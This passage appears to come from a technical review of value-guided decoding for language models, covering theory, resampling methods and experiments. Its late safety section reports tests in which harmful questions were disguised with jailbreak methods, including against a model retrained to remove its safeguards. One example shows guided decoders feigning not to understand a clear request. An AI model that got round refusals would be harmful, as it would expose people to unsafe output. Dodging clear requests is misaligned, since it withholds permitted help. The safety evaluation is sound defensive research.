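Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a run needs only about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. With accurate values, the walk is about as likely to delete a token as to add one, and a walk that moves forward or back at random needs about H² steps to travel a distance of H. A run may end at a complete response only about once in H tries, so the total is about H³ steps, which a modified version reduces to H². For 100 tokens, H² is on the order of 10,000 steps instead of 100. Treating blocks of tokens as single steps would reduce H. In their experiments, they stop at the first complete response, which the proof doesn't cover.

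This guarantee requires the exact final reward and a bound on the error at every prefix. A second theorem doesn't require the exact final reward, and it needs bounds only on the averages of Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ over prefixes of the target's responses. The number of steps then grows as H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. For responses that together make up most of the target's probability, VGB generates each one with a probability at least on the order of 1/H times its probability under the target.

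Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, any sampler needs on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) steps to generate T tokens, where ε is the Bellman error. For a 5% error and 1,000 tokens, that is about 10^14 steps. This is compatible with VGB's guarantee, which assumes that Ŵ stays within a fixed factor of the truth, because 5% Bellman errors that are all in the same direction can make Ŵ wrong by a factor of 1.05^1000. In the letter example, the Bellman error is also 5% at every step, but Ŵ is never more than 10% off, so backtracking works.

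The walk generalises a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for turning approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random processes that can return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to models that fill in tokens in any order.

Zhu and Lu also analyse a correction applied to complete responses rather than individual tokens. The decoder generates a complete guided response, then another, and decides at random whether to replace the old one with the new one. The acceptance probability depends on the final rewards and the accumulated factors Ŵ/M, so it cancels the unintended reward. When the Bellman error is of order 1/T, where T is the response length, the computation required grows as T³, the same rate they give for VGB.

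### Resampling among parallel responses

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo writes many responses at once and moves computation from weak ones to strong ones. In the version that *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* adapts to language models, the estimates Ŵ are called twist functions. For N partial responses, the basic procedure at each position is:

1. Extend each partial response by one token from the base model.
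2. Give it a weight equal to Ŵ of the new prefix divided by Ŵ of the old one.
3. Draw N partial responses from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to these weights.

If four responses have weights of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, each weight is also the average number of copies of that response that survive. At the last position, the true exp(r/η) replaces the estimate, so the method approaches the correct target as N grows, even if the earlier values are wrong.

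The random draw in step 3 matters because, as Rohatgi and colleagues show, beam search, which keeps only the prefixes with the highest values, can fail even when every value is an exact expected reward. In a 20-token version of their example, a response that starts with 1 always gets a reward of about 0.002. A response that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is about 0.001. Unless beam search keeps more than 512 prefixes at a time, it discards every prefix that starts with 0, so its final reward is about 0.002. Sampling responses in proportion to base probability times reward gives an average reward above 1/3.

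Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether resampling has guarantees comparable to VGB's. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its total variation distance from the target is at most

√( H² · C · (D + 1) / N )

where C is the token-level coverage coefficient and D measures the error in the values. D is the average of Ŵ/W times the average of W/Ŵ, minus 1, with both averages over the target's prefixes, at whichever position makes it largest. Multiplying every value at a position by the same constant leaves D unchanged. The method also needs only H rounds of parallel computation, whereas VGB must take its H² or more steps one after another.

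The bound can require a very large N. In the letter example with 100 letters, D is only 0.002, but guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 1.5 million parallel responses. Even with perfect values, the method needs at least on the order of √H responses, because they compete for places and some good ones are eliminated by chance. With perfect values, a single response guided token by token would be exact.

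Golowich and colleagues remove this weakness with a variant that picks a partial response at random and extends it by one token. It keeps the result with probability proportional to Ŵ(new)/Ŵ(old) and repeats the process until it has kept N. With N = 1, this is ordinary value-guided decoding. For the letter example, the variant's bound is about 2,200 responses instead of 1.5 million. They also prove that if values are wrong by a constant factor, any method that chooses which partial responses to keep without using later values needs more responses as the length H increases, with the number growing at least nearly as fast as log H.

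In practice, resampling can also reduce the variety of responses. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that overconfident value networks assign such uneven weights that copies of a few responses dominate the sample, and the method becomes a nearly greedy search.

A decoder can be more useful even when it matches its target distribution less closely. On ten mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply a value network separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Settings with a larger D often gave more correct answers, the opposite of what the bound suggests. They suspect that sharper values eliminate wrong solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. Losing correct solutions counts as error when the aim is to reproduce a distribution, but it does little harm to a user who needs one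 correct answer.

### What neither method can repair

Resampling can only copy tokens that some response contains. If the right next token has a base probability of 0.001, there is a 97% chance that none of 32 parallel responses will contain it at that position. It helps to draw tokens from the guided distribution instead of the base distribution, or to weigh the whole vocabulary as VGB does, if the value network gives the right token a high value.

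The target imposes a stricter limit because it includes the base model's probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, guidance can multiply a response's probability by at most e^10, or about 22,000. A perfect answer with a base probability of 10^−12 therefore has a probability of at most about 2 × 10^−8, even under exact sampling. Making that answer common requires a much smaller η or a change to the base model.

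Both methods also need values that are informative early in the text. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task with one correct response among 2^H and a value function that is zero for the first half of the text and exact afterwards. At H = 100, no value is wrong by more than about 10^−15, yet a decoder must search for the first 50 tokens without guidance, so a small absolute error is not enough. They also prove that a small mean squared error in the soft Q-values is not enough for any algorithm without access to the final reward, even if the error is small on text from both the base model and the target.

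Finally, both methods are exact because they use the reward at the end of the response. If that reward comes from a flawed reward model, better sampling will reproduce its mistakes more faithfully.

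## Controlled experiments with a known answer

Guidance may raise a chatbot's score because the learned values are accurate, or because the grader gives longer text higher scores. Small artificial tasks help separate such causes, because a program can check every answer or researchers can change one component and hold the rest fixed.

### Star graphs: a wrong first step

A star graph has a central node with d separate paths leading out of it. The prompt gives the edges, the centre, and a goal at the end of one path, and the model must write out the route from the centre to the goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because each node after that has just one way onward.

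Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 such graphs with correct routes, following a design by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The models were nearly perfect on the training graphs. On new graphs, they picked a first node at random and followed that path to its end, so they were right 1/d of the time (50% with two paths and 20% with five). Next-token training encourages this shortcut because the model is given the correct earlier nodes at every step, so it can predict almost every token by looking up the next edge.

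Guidance repaired the error, bringing accuracy on new graphs close to 100% with soft values and to a similar level with expected values. Methods that changed the model's own weights did not repair it. Accuracy stayed at 1/d or lower with REINFORCE, which makes rewarded samples more likely, and with RPO, a variant of DPO. With DPO, accuracy fell to 0 on the graphs with three and five paths because training lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected routes.

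The two kinds of value perform alike because the base model follows its path to the end once the first node is fixed. The final reward is then almost certain to be 1 on the right path and 0 on the others, and a reward with no spread has the same expected and soft value. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two a decoder should add.

It does show that the ranking in the base logits hardly matters at a decisive step, as long as the right node keeps some probability. Suppose the base model gives each of five first nodes a probability of 0.2. At η = 0.1, a value gap of 1 multiplies the right node's odds by about 22,000, which raises its probability to 0.9998. If the base model instead strongly preferred a wrong node and gave the right one a probability of only 0.01, guidance would raise it to about 0.996. The base model is still useful because it limits the first step to plausible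 nodes and generates the rest of the path.

At the first step, though, the base logits forecast success only on the training graphs. There they pick out the node that leads to the goal, but on new graphs they do no better than chance. The logits necessarily imply a reward in both cases, but that reward does not transfer. The value network did transfer, so the prompt contains enough information for a network to learn the right choice.

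Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning methods failed because a shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn. A lack of good samples is unlikely to be the reason, at least for REINFORCE, because a model that guesses at random produces a correct route once in every d attempts. The result may depend on training details, and it covers only small models and three graph sizes.

### Wordle and dialogue: how far ahead the values look

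In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right. Snell and colleagues built a dataset of games from three artificial players. One plays well, one starts the same way and then plays badly, and one is mediocre throughout. The opening the first two players share therefore has a poor average result, even though it leads to the best games.

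Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with "single-step" values, which are plain averages obtained by setting τ = 0.5 in ILQL. Suppose the shared opening leads equally often to a result of 1 and a result of 0, and the mediocre player always gets 0.6. The opening's single-step value is 0.5, which is below the mediocre player's 0.6, but with τ = 0.8 its value is 0.8. The trained networks showed the same difference. ILQL gave higher values to the opening moves that the best games share, while the single-step network gave higher values to the mediocre ones. This test compared predicted values instead of game scores, but ILQL also outscored single-step values on real games collected from Twitter.

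A dialogue task shows how much this extra foresight helps when the data are less contrived. The model asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for each turn in which a program can't identify the picture from the answers. Two variants of the reward also subtract points when the other speaker answers "yes" or "no", or gives any of a list of uninformative replies. Such answers are common in the training dialogues, so these variants reward behavior that differs from what the imitation model learned.

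| Decoder | Original reward | Yes/no answers penalised | Uninformative answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues only | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

With the original reward, the data are already close to optimal and the added term contributes almost nothing. With the other two, guidance makes a large difference, and single-step values achieve about 94% and 88% of ILQL's improvement over the imitation model. Most of the benefit comes from having a forecast at all, and a smaller part from assuming better choices later. The comparison slightly favours ILQL, because Snell and colleagues reported the best of twelve settings for it and the best of three for single-step values. Some of the twelve used the Q-values without the imitation model's logits,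 so we can't tell from the scores how much those logits contributed.

Another experiment kept ILQL's values fixed and changed only how the system used them. On the yes/no task, adding the values to the logits scored −5.57. Training a new policy on examples weighted by the same values scored −5.96, and its results varied about six times as much between settings. As with the star graphs, the values were easier to use as a separate term than through a change to the weights. Token-by-token guidance also did better than choosing among complete utterances, scoring −5.91 against −7.35 with single-step values.

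On Reddit comments, ILQL and single-step values both eliminated comments that a toxicity filter would flag, whereas a model trained only on non-toxic comments still produced some. When the training reward came from real votes, which are noisy, ILQL scored 9.83 out of a possible 10 and single-step values scored 6.23. When a trained model supplied the reward, both scored 10.

### Brackets and test cases: accuracy against variety

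Rohatgi and colleagues constructed the value error by hand in the earlier example of a decoder that writes too many a's. They then repeated the task with normally trained value networks and measured the KL divergence from the exact target. VGB, which can delete tokens, stayed closer to the target than token-by-token guidance, and its advantage grew with text length.

They next trained a small transformer on strings of 32 balanced brackets, in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. The model completed familiar openings almost perfectly but often failed on openings with many round brackets. For one opening of 16 round brackets, they trained a value network on 10,000 of the model's own completions. They then compared VGB with two blockwise methods, testing five block lengths and five numbers of candidates for each, and let the blockwise methods make no more base-model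 queries than VGB. No blockwise setting beat VGB on both the share of completions that were correct and the variety of correct completions.

On 12 other unfamiliar openings, VGB also matched the target distribution better than token-by-token guidance once the value network had trained for a few epochs, and it needed fewer queries than rejection sampling of whole responses. The base model's logits were unreliable on these openings, but a value network trained on the model's successes and failures corrected much of the problem. How the decoder used the values determined whether it found many of the correct answers or only a few.

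The advantage was smaller in a more realistic task, in which a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Rohatgi and colleagues collected 1,000 valid test cases per method in each of 20 runs and compared them with the target. VGB's error on the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for token-by-token guidance, a gap of about twice its standard error. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and on the share of distinct tests (37.4% and 37.0%).

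Another experiment used no trained value network. The model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method deletes every token that contains an "e" and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. After "in this day and", for example, the natural next word, "age", is forbidden, and the decoder must continue with something odd. Rohatgi and colleagues gave every permitted prefix a value that depends only on its length. Such a value can't affect the choice between permitted tokens, but it controls how readily VGB backtracks. A language-model judge found VGB's text more coherent, and a larger model gave it a higher probability. Because the value didn't change how the permitted tokens were ranked, the improvement came entirely from revising earlier choices.

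### Shuffled and shared values

If guidance works because the values are informative, then giving the same values to the wrong tokens should make the results worse. *Q-Steer* (Wang, Bi and Song, 2026) tests this on models that write molecules as strings of characters. A program scores each finished molecule for a chosen property, and the model can use up to 10,000 of these scores to improve. A separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts the final score for each possible next token.

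At every step, Q-Steer takes each valid token's predicted value, subtracts the mean over all valid tokens, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by β = 0.5 and adds the result to the token's logit. A token whose predicted value is one standard deviation above the mean therefore becomes 1.65 times as likely relative to a token at the mean. Of two controls that used the same procedure, one gave every token the average value for that prefix and the other moved the values to different tokens. The table shows the change in mean score relative to unguided training over 23 tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

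| Added term | Change in mean score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | +0.034 | 19 of 23 |
| Same value for all tokens | +0.002 | 12 of 23 |
| Values moved to the wrong tokens | −0.046 | 3 of 23 |

A value shared by all tokens cancels in the softmax, so the change of 0.002 mostly reflects chance variation. The shuffled values are the same sizes as the correct ones, yet they lower the score. These controls rule out the possibility that any change to the logits, or any sharpening of the distribution, would have helped. The added term helps through the differences it creates between tokens at the same prefix.

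Q-Steer does not add the exact soft correction. It divides by the standard deviation, which makes the guidance equally strong whether the choice decides the outcome or hardly affects it. The values are also ordinary averages, learned from a fixed set of scored molecules.

In a shorter test on six tasks, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the gain from 0.059 to 0.101, but raising it to 1 added almost nothing. The share of valid molecules that were unique fell by 12 percentage points at β = 0.25 and by 22 points at β = 1. Across two kinds of model and four training methods, guidance always raised the average score but often did not improve the ten best molecules. In the version used for the controls, it improved them on only 7 of 23 tasks.

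The base model was still learning from guided samples in all these runs, so part of the gain may have moved from the added term into the base logits. The frozen network had also been trained on scored molecules that did not count towards the budget of 10,000, so the gain over unguided training partly reflects extra data. Neither point weakens the comparison between correct and shuffled values, but Wang and colleagues ran those controls with only one model and one training method.

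### Guiding only some positions

Q-Steer adds its term at every token. Hu and colleagues varied how many positions receive guidance and how the decoder chooses them. Their preferred rule guides a token only when the entropy of the base model's distribution exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1, slightly less than the entropy of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

For nearly all models, the score peaked when the decoder guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding more didn't raise the score further and sometimes lowered it. Choosing the same number of positions at random did worse than choosing by entropy, so the benefit doesn't come just from intervening less often. Guiding only the opening tokens worked fairly well for safety, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses, but it soon stopped helping and did poorly on general helpfulness.

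The decoding rule suggests why positions where the base model is confident matter less. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a rival 0.01, then at η = 1, the setting in these experiments, the rival needs a value advantage of 4.6 to become equally likely. A smaller advantage changes little. A larger one overrides the base model's near-certain choice, and an error in the value network can easily produce it when rewards range over tens of points. With exact soft values, full guidance could not do worse than partial guidance on the penalised objective, so the decline at high percentages most likely comes from value errors. This suggests that confident base logits are often more reliable than the values that would correct them.

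Hu and colleagues also compared sources of token values, with guidance applied at every token. The scores below are averages from a reward model on 100 safety prompts and 100 general prompts, and higher is better.

| Source of the values | Qwen3-1.7B, safety | Qwen3-1.7B, general | Llama-3.2-1B, safety | Llama-3.2-1B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −6.5 | 1.8 | −21.2 | −18.0 |
| Reward model applied to partial text (ARGS) | −3.5 | −9.6 | −17.3 | −18.1 |
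| Transfer decoding | −4.5 | −2.9 | −18.4 | −18.7 |
| Regression at every prefix | 13.0 | 3.1 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Regression on the average over prefixes | 16.3 | 5.5 | −3.8 | −8.5 |

The poor results for ARGS are consistent with the proof that a reward model trained on whole responses can give partial text any score. The last row is more surprising, because its loss requires only that the average of a response's prefix values match the final reward. Values of 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 6 fit a reward of 2 equally well. In theory, this leaves the individual values almost as free as those in ARGS, but the network trained with this loss gave lower values to damaged passages, while regression at every prefix produced nearly uniform values after the opening. As in Q-Steer, values that barely differ between tokens have little effect on which token is chosen, even if they are right on average.

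The grader in these tests comes from the same family of reward models as the one that supplied the training rewards, so the two may share biases, though Hu and colleagues found similar trends with GPT-4o as the judge. They also note that high entropy is only a rough guide to importance, since a token with high probability can still have large consequences. Guidance also cannot supply every skill. Guided Qwen3 base models often matched their developer's instruction-tuned versions. Guided Llama base models did so on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because their text was less fluent to begin with.

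### One correction for every position

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, removed the added term's dependence on context. They add one fixed number per vocabulary token to the logits, and the numbers stay the same for every prompt and every position. Such a list can equal the ideal correction G only if

G(s, a)/η = δ(a) + c(s)

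where δ(a) is the fixed number for token a, and c(s) is the same for every token at prefix s. The earlier example in which the reward is the fraction of 1s meets this condition, because its best policy is the same at every position. Star graphs do not, since the right first node changes with the prompt.

To estimate δ, the researchers sample responses from the base model and pick positions at random. When the reward is correctness, they estimate how often a response would end correctly if token a were placed at a random position, then smooth that estimate and take its logarithm. They weight each occurrence of a token by the inverse of its base probability, to correct for the model writing some tokens less often than others. The method needs output probabilities and rewards but no gradients.

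On 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the fixed list raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%. On 45 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, only three more correct answers. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning did better than the list. A version with 32 numbers, each shared by a group of similar-looking tokens, scored close to the base model, so the gain depended on distinctions between individual tokens.

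The learned numbers raise the probability of layout marks, digits, phrases that open a solution and a string that ends it. They lower the probability of restating the question or turning the answer into a tutorial. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the list improves formatting and stopping but can't supply reasoning. A list learned with a reward for brevity shortened Llama's answers from 941 to 864 tokens on average but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. The strength of the bias also has to be chosen carefully. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) tested a related method that adds a fixed bias only to tokens among the base model's top candidates, and found that a bias of 1 hardly changed the text, while a bias of 2 began to override the context.

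The model's formatting may have had unusually large room for improvement in this experiment. The same Llama model solved only 34% of a set of school mathematics problems before any adjustment, and the test counted an answer as wrong if the grading program could not extract it. Zhou and colleagues measured 83% for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size on that benchmark, with different prompts and sampling. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to answers not being in the expected form. If a value network adds two or three points in mathematics, some of that gain could also come from better formatting, and comparing the network with a fixed list of biases would show how much.

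## Results on preference and safety tasks

No program can check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is good. Experiments on these qualities guide generation with a reward model trained on human preferences, and most use another language model to judge the result. These tasks are closer to everyday use than the ones with star graphs and bracket strings, but it is harder to tell why a score went up.

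### The controlled decoding experiments

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Mudgal and colleagues guided PaLM 2-XXS, a very small Google model, using value networks initialized from the same model. They tested three rewards: the logarithm of the response's length; the log-probability that a response is helpful and harmless, according to a classifier trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences; and a similar score for summaries of Reddit posts. For helpfulness and summaries, they used a much larger PaLM 2 model to compare each method's responses with the base model's.

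The experiments compared guidance with best-of-K sampling and with three kinds of fine-tuning: DPO, its variant IPO, and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The plots show how each method's reward or win rate changes with its KL divergence from the base model as the method's strength varies. A method is better if it gains more at the same KL. For best-of-K and blockwise guidance, the plots use an upper bound on the KL, calculated from the number of candidates. The true KL may be lower, so the plots can only understate how well these two methods perform.

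Response length is the cleanest test because it can be measured by counting tokens. Tokenwise guidance gave a better trade-off between length and KL than all three kinds of fine-tuning, and blockwise guidance did better still. With 6 candidates per block, blockwise guidance matched the length and KL of best-of-50 while generating about an eighth as much text. The KL bound is 0.96 for one choice among 6 blocks and 2.93 for one choice among 50 responses, so the two methods have equal KL when a response takes about three blocks.

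This result required the bootstrapped value network, CD-Q. Blockwise guidance with CD-FUDGE, which learns from final scores, did noticeably worse. When Mudgal and colleagues used both networks to predict the length of finished responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier.

On helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise guidance gave little improvement over the other methods. Blockwise guidance gave a substantial improvement with either value network, but did not match best-of-K. The summarisation results were similar, and blockwise guidance did better than IPO but worse than best-of-K.

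One likely reason is the limited accuracy of the value networks. Mudgal and colleagues tested them on 1,500 pairs of complete responses from Anthropic's dataset, where chance accuracy is 50%. The reward model scored the response that people preferred higher in 71% of pairs, and both value networks did so in about 63%. The networks are probably less accurate on partial text, where they must also predict how the response will continue. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. The networks had also trained on responses to Reddit conversations, whereas the reward model had trained on the same kind of pairs as the test.

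### Why blocks helped more than tokens

Only the tokenwise runs test the additive formula, because their results depend on the size of the gaps between values. Blockwise guidance would select the same passage even if every value were doubled. Most of the gain comes from selection, as in best-of-K, which works whether or not the base logits represent anything beyond probabilities.

Blocks also make the value network's task easier. If its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the network correctly ranks two candidate tokens whose true values differ by 0.1 only 56% of the time. For two longer passages whose true values differ by 1, it is right 92% of the time. This fits another finding by Mudgal and colleagues, that larger blocks generally gave better trade-offs, up to the largest size they tried, 32 tokens. However, part of the disadvantage of short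 blocks may come from the KL bound, because short candidates are often identical, which makes the true KL smaller than the bound.

Length may have suited tokenwise guidance because a single token, the end marker, affects it so much. Few individual words affect a reply's helpfulness to that degree. Stopping a response after 20 tokens instead of 60 lowers the length reward by log 3, or about 1.1. At η = 0.5, a value gap of that size divides the odds of the end marker by nine.

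The weak tokenwise results on helpfulness are not good evidence against reading the logits as a soft Q prior, because the decoder added noisy estimates of the expected value, while the additive identity requires the exact soft value. But the strong blockwise results do not support this reading.

### Moving a value network to another base model

Mudgal and colleagues also used the value network trained for PaLM 2-XXS to guide larger models without retraining it. They guided PaLM 2-S towards longer responses and PaLM 2-XS towards helpful and harmless ones. Guidance performed about as well as best-of-K in both cases. The helpfulness result is surprising because guidance had done worse than best-of-K on the original base model.

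In 2026, Liu and colleagues found similar transfer with Llama models. They trained a value network on responses a 3-billion-parameter model generated with and without guidance, then used the network to guide models of three sizes in an instruction-following task. The decoder sampled several continuations of each partial response and kept the ones with the highest values.

| Base model | Reward without guidance | Reward with guidance | Gain |
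|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| 3 billion parameters | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

By this measure, each guided model scored higher than the next larger unguided model. But the value network was trained to predict the same reward model that produced these scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that reward model.

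The additive identity requires values based on the new base model's own completions, which none of these networks was trained on. Their success suggests that related models complete a given text similarly enough for the ranking of candidates to carry over. Liu and colleagues' search needs only a correct ranking, so this transfer is little evidence that the sizes of the values were right.

Mudgal and colleagues also applied their value network to a base model they had already trained with DPO. At a total KL of about 5, this combination with 8 candidates per block matched or slightly beat the original base model with 32. DPO had already moved the base logits towards the reward, so better candidates appeared in a smaller sample. The KL comparison is approximate because they calculated the total by adding the DPO model's KL to the bound for block selection. Selection favours responses that DPO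 also made more likely, so the true total could be higher than this sum.

To equalise the compute used for generation, they also compared blockwise guidance with best-of-K sampling from the DPO model at the same K. On response length, guiding the original model did better at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. On helpfulness, they tested only K = 4 and used the DPO model for both methods, and selecting blocks did about as well as selecting whole responses.

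### Other tokenwise methods from 2024

Mudgal and colleagues' tokenwise result on helpfulness was weak, but Han and colleagues later reported that Value Augmented Sampling outperformed both PPO and DPO and was comparable to best-of-128 while using less compute at inference. A workshop version, *Value Augmented Sampling* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), also reports that the method taught GPT-3.5, a closed commercial model, to use a new programming interface. For Anthropic's preference data, Han and colleagues paired a Llama 2 base model of 7 billion parameters with a value network of about 1 billion.

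Rashid and colleagues compared their prefix-preference method with several alternatives in their 2024 paper. The table gives average rewards on 100 prompts per task, scored by a different reward model from the one that guided generation. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama 2 7B) | Instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
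|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Prefix preferences | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

Tokenwise guidance with prefix preferences did as well as best-of-10 on summaries, but on dialogue and instructions it improved on the unguided model only about a third as much as best-of-10 did. The differences among the three tokenwise methods on dialogue were small compared with their standard errors of about 0.2.

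Results were broadly similar with GPT-4 as judge. Prefix preferences beat controlled decoding in 75% of summaries and 52% of dialogues, with another 8% of dialogues tied. Against best-of-10, it won 55% of comparisons on summaries but only 36% on dialogue and 29% on instructions. It lost to DPO on dialogue, winning 27% of comparisons and tying 14%, but beat it on instructions, winning 65%. Human raters also preferred it to ARGS, controlled decoding and DPO on instructions.

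The translation results were less certain. The method raised the average English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 33.2, while ARGS lowered it to 29.4. The standard errors were about 3.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues' transfer decoding starts from a DPO-trained model and estimates each candidate token's value by having that model finish the response. They compared it with other decoders on 300 prompts in each of three settings, using Mistral, Pythia and OpenChat models of about 7 billion parameters and their DPO-trained counterparts. GPT-4 rated transfer decoding's responses at least as highly as those from DPO alone in 70–77% of cases, and at least as highly as those from controlled decoding in 65–67%. These figures include ties, so they don't show how often transfer decoding won. The controlled decoding baseline was also an approximation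 without a trained value network.

When the available model had been tuned for a different reward, correcting for the mismatch gave higher average rewards than using its completions unchanged. But with ten candidates per token, a 200-token response requires about 200,000 tokens of trial completions, the equivalent of 1,000 full responses. Comparing the method with a single DPO response doesn't show whether the extra computation was worthwhile.

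### A better value network with the same base logits

In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated several of these comparisons with newer models. Their own method, iterative value refinement, trains the value network for a second round on responses from the guided model. For dialogue, they guided Llama 3 8B with a 1-billion-parameter value network and used GPT-4 to compare the guided responses with the base model's on 300 prompts.

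In the table, "sampling" means adding values to the log-probabilities, and "block search" means keeping the highest-valued continuations. The rewards are approximate.

| Method | Reward, sampling | Reward, block search | GPT-4 win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | 1.3 | 2.7 | 65% |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 1.5 | 2.7 | 68% |
| DPO | 1.65 | not applicable | 72% |
| Iterative value refinement | 1.75 | 3.1 | 78% |

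In this comparison, Value Augmented Sampling ranked below DPO, whereas Han and colleagues reported the opposite order. The two studies used different base models and value networks, so both results can be right, but they show that the ranking depends on the setup.

Every guided decoder in the table used the same base logits, so the rise from 1.3 to 1.75 under sampling comes entirely from a better added term. The summarisation results support the same conclusion. At a KL of 0.8, iterative value refinement reached a reward of about 3.5, while the other guided decoders stayed below 3.2 and their rewards began to fall once the KL passed 0.4. Errors in the values probably caused this decline, as in the experiments on guiding only some positions.

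Selection again produced higher rewards than reweighting with the same networks. This comparison doesn't hold KL constant, because block search has no penalty for departing from the base model. Liu and colleagues measured KL per token, and a KL of 0.3 at each of 100 tokens would add up to 30 over the whole response. Mudgal and colleagues measured KL over whole responses and disregarded values above 10, where they saw clear signs of overfitting.

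In the sampling runs, the decoder added values only at every second token for summaries and every fourth token for dialogue. In a separate comparison, these intervals worked at least as well as guiding every token, and guiding every fourth token was 2.7 to 4.4 times as fast.

### Judges, reward models and computation

Reward models and language-model judges can rank methods differently. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, the reward model gave ARGS a higher score than DPO, 1.57 against 0.81. But GPT-4 preferred the prefix-preference method's summaries to those from ARGS in 73% of comparisons and to those from DPO in 59%, which suggests that it would rank DPO above ARGS.

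A response can also get a high score from a reward model without being a good answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to leave work early while still appearing to be there. The base model suggests using a remote connection. All four guided decoders, including iterative value refinement, reply that they don't understand or don't know what the user means, although the request is clear. In another example, iterative value refinement produces the claim that sharks can't easily go extinct because of their skeletons. Liu and colleagues use GPT-4's judgments as a secondary check on rewards, but neither measure is designed to catch a confident factual error.

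Longer answers can also inflate a score. For instruction following, Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts GPT-4's judgments for answer length. Iterative value refinement had the highest adjusted win rate of the guided decoders, at 26.0%, so longer answers alone don't explain its advantage on that test.

The methods also differ in how much computation they use, and guidance doesn't always use less. On Llama 2 7B, best-of-10 produced better dialogue than prefix preferences but used nearly seven times the total compute. The open models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and all are far weaker than current leading systems. A stronger base model might leave guidance less to correct or give it better candidates, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

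### Safety, and filtering only low-value tokens

Liu and colleagues also tested whether guidance makes models safer. They disguised harmful questions using various jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version that someone else had retrained to remove its safeguards. An automatic safety classifier judged the responses to 200 test questions.

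| Value network | Safe responses, standard model | Safe responses, model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on the standard model | 96.1% | 81.0% |
| Trained on the model without safeguards | 97.5% | 86.2% |

The value network trained on the less safe model did better on both models, even though it was not trained on the standard one. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the less safe model's responses were more varied. A simpler possibility is that the standard model rarely gave unsafe answers, so its value network had few unsafe examples to learn from. On the standard model, the difference between the two networks was about three responses in 200.

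Stronger protection usually changes harmless responses too. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to limit this side effect. A small network uses the base model's internal state to estimate the probability that the response will end safely. The decoder draws a token from the base model, keeps it if the estimate after that token is at least a threshold c, and otherwise tries another. If every token in a fixed batch fails, it keeps the one with the highest estimate. The base logits only set the relative odds among acceptable tokens, so the method doesn't depend on interpreting them as values.

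An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe anyway. With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe responses affected is at most

c/(1 − c) · average of (1 − p)/p over prompts with safe responses

where p is the base model's probability of answering a prompt safely. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.2 affects at most 3%.

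Learned values can break this guarantee, so the method sets the threshold from data. It collects safe responses from the base model and records the lowest value estimate in each. The threshold is the highest one that leaves at most a chosen share, α, of these minimums below it, with a small correction for sample size. On average, this limit on the share below the threshold also holds for new safe responses of the same kind, however poor the value network is. A poor network lowers the threshold, however, and so weakens protection.

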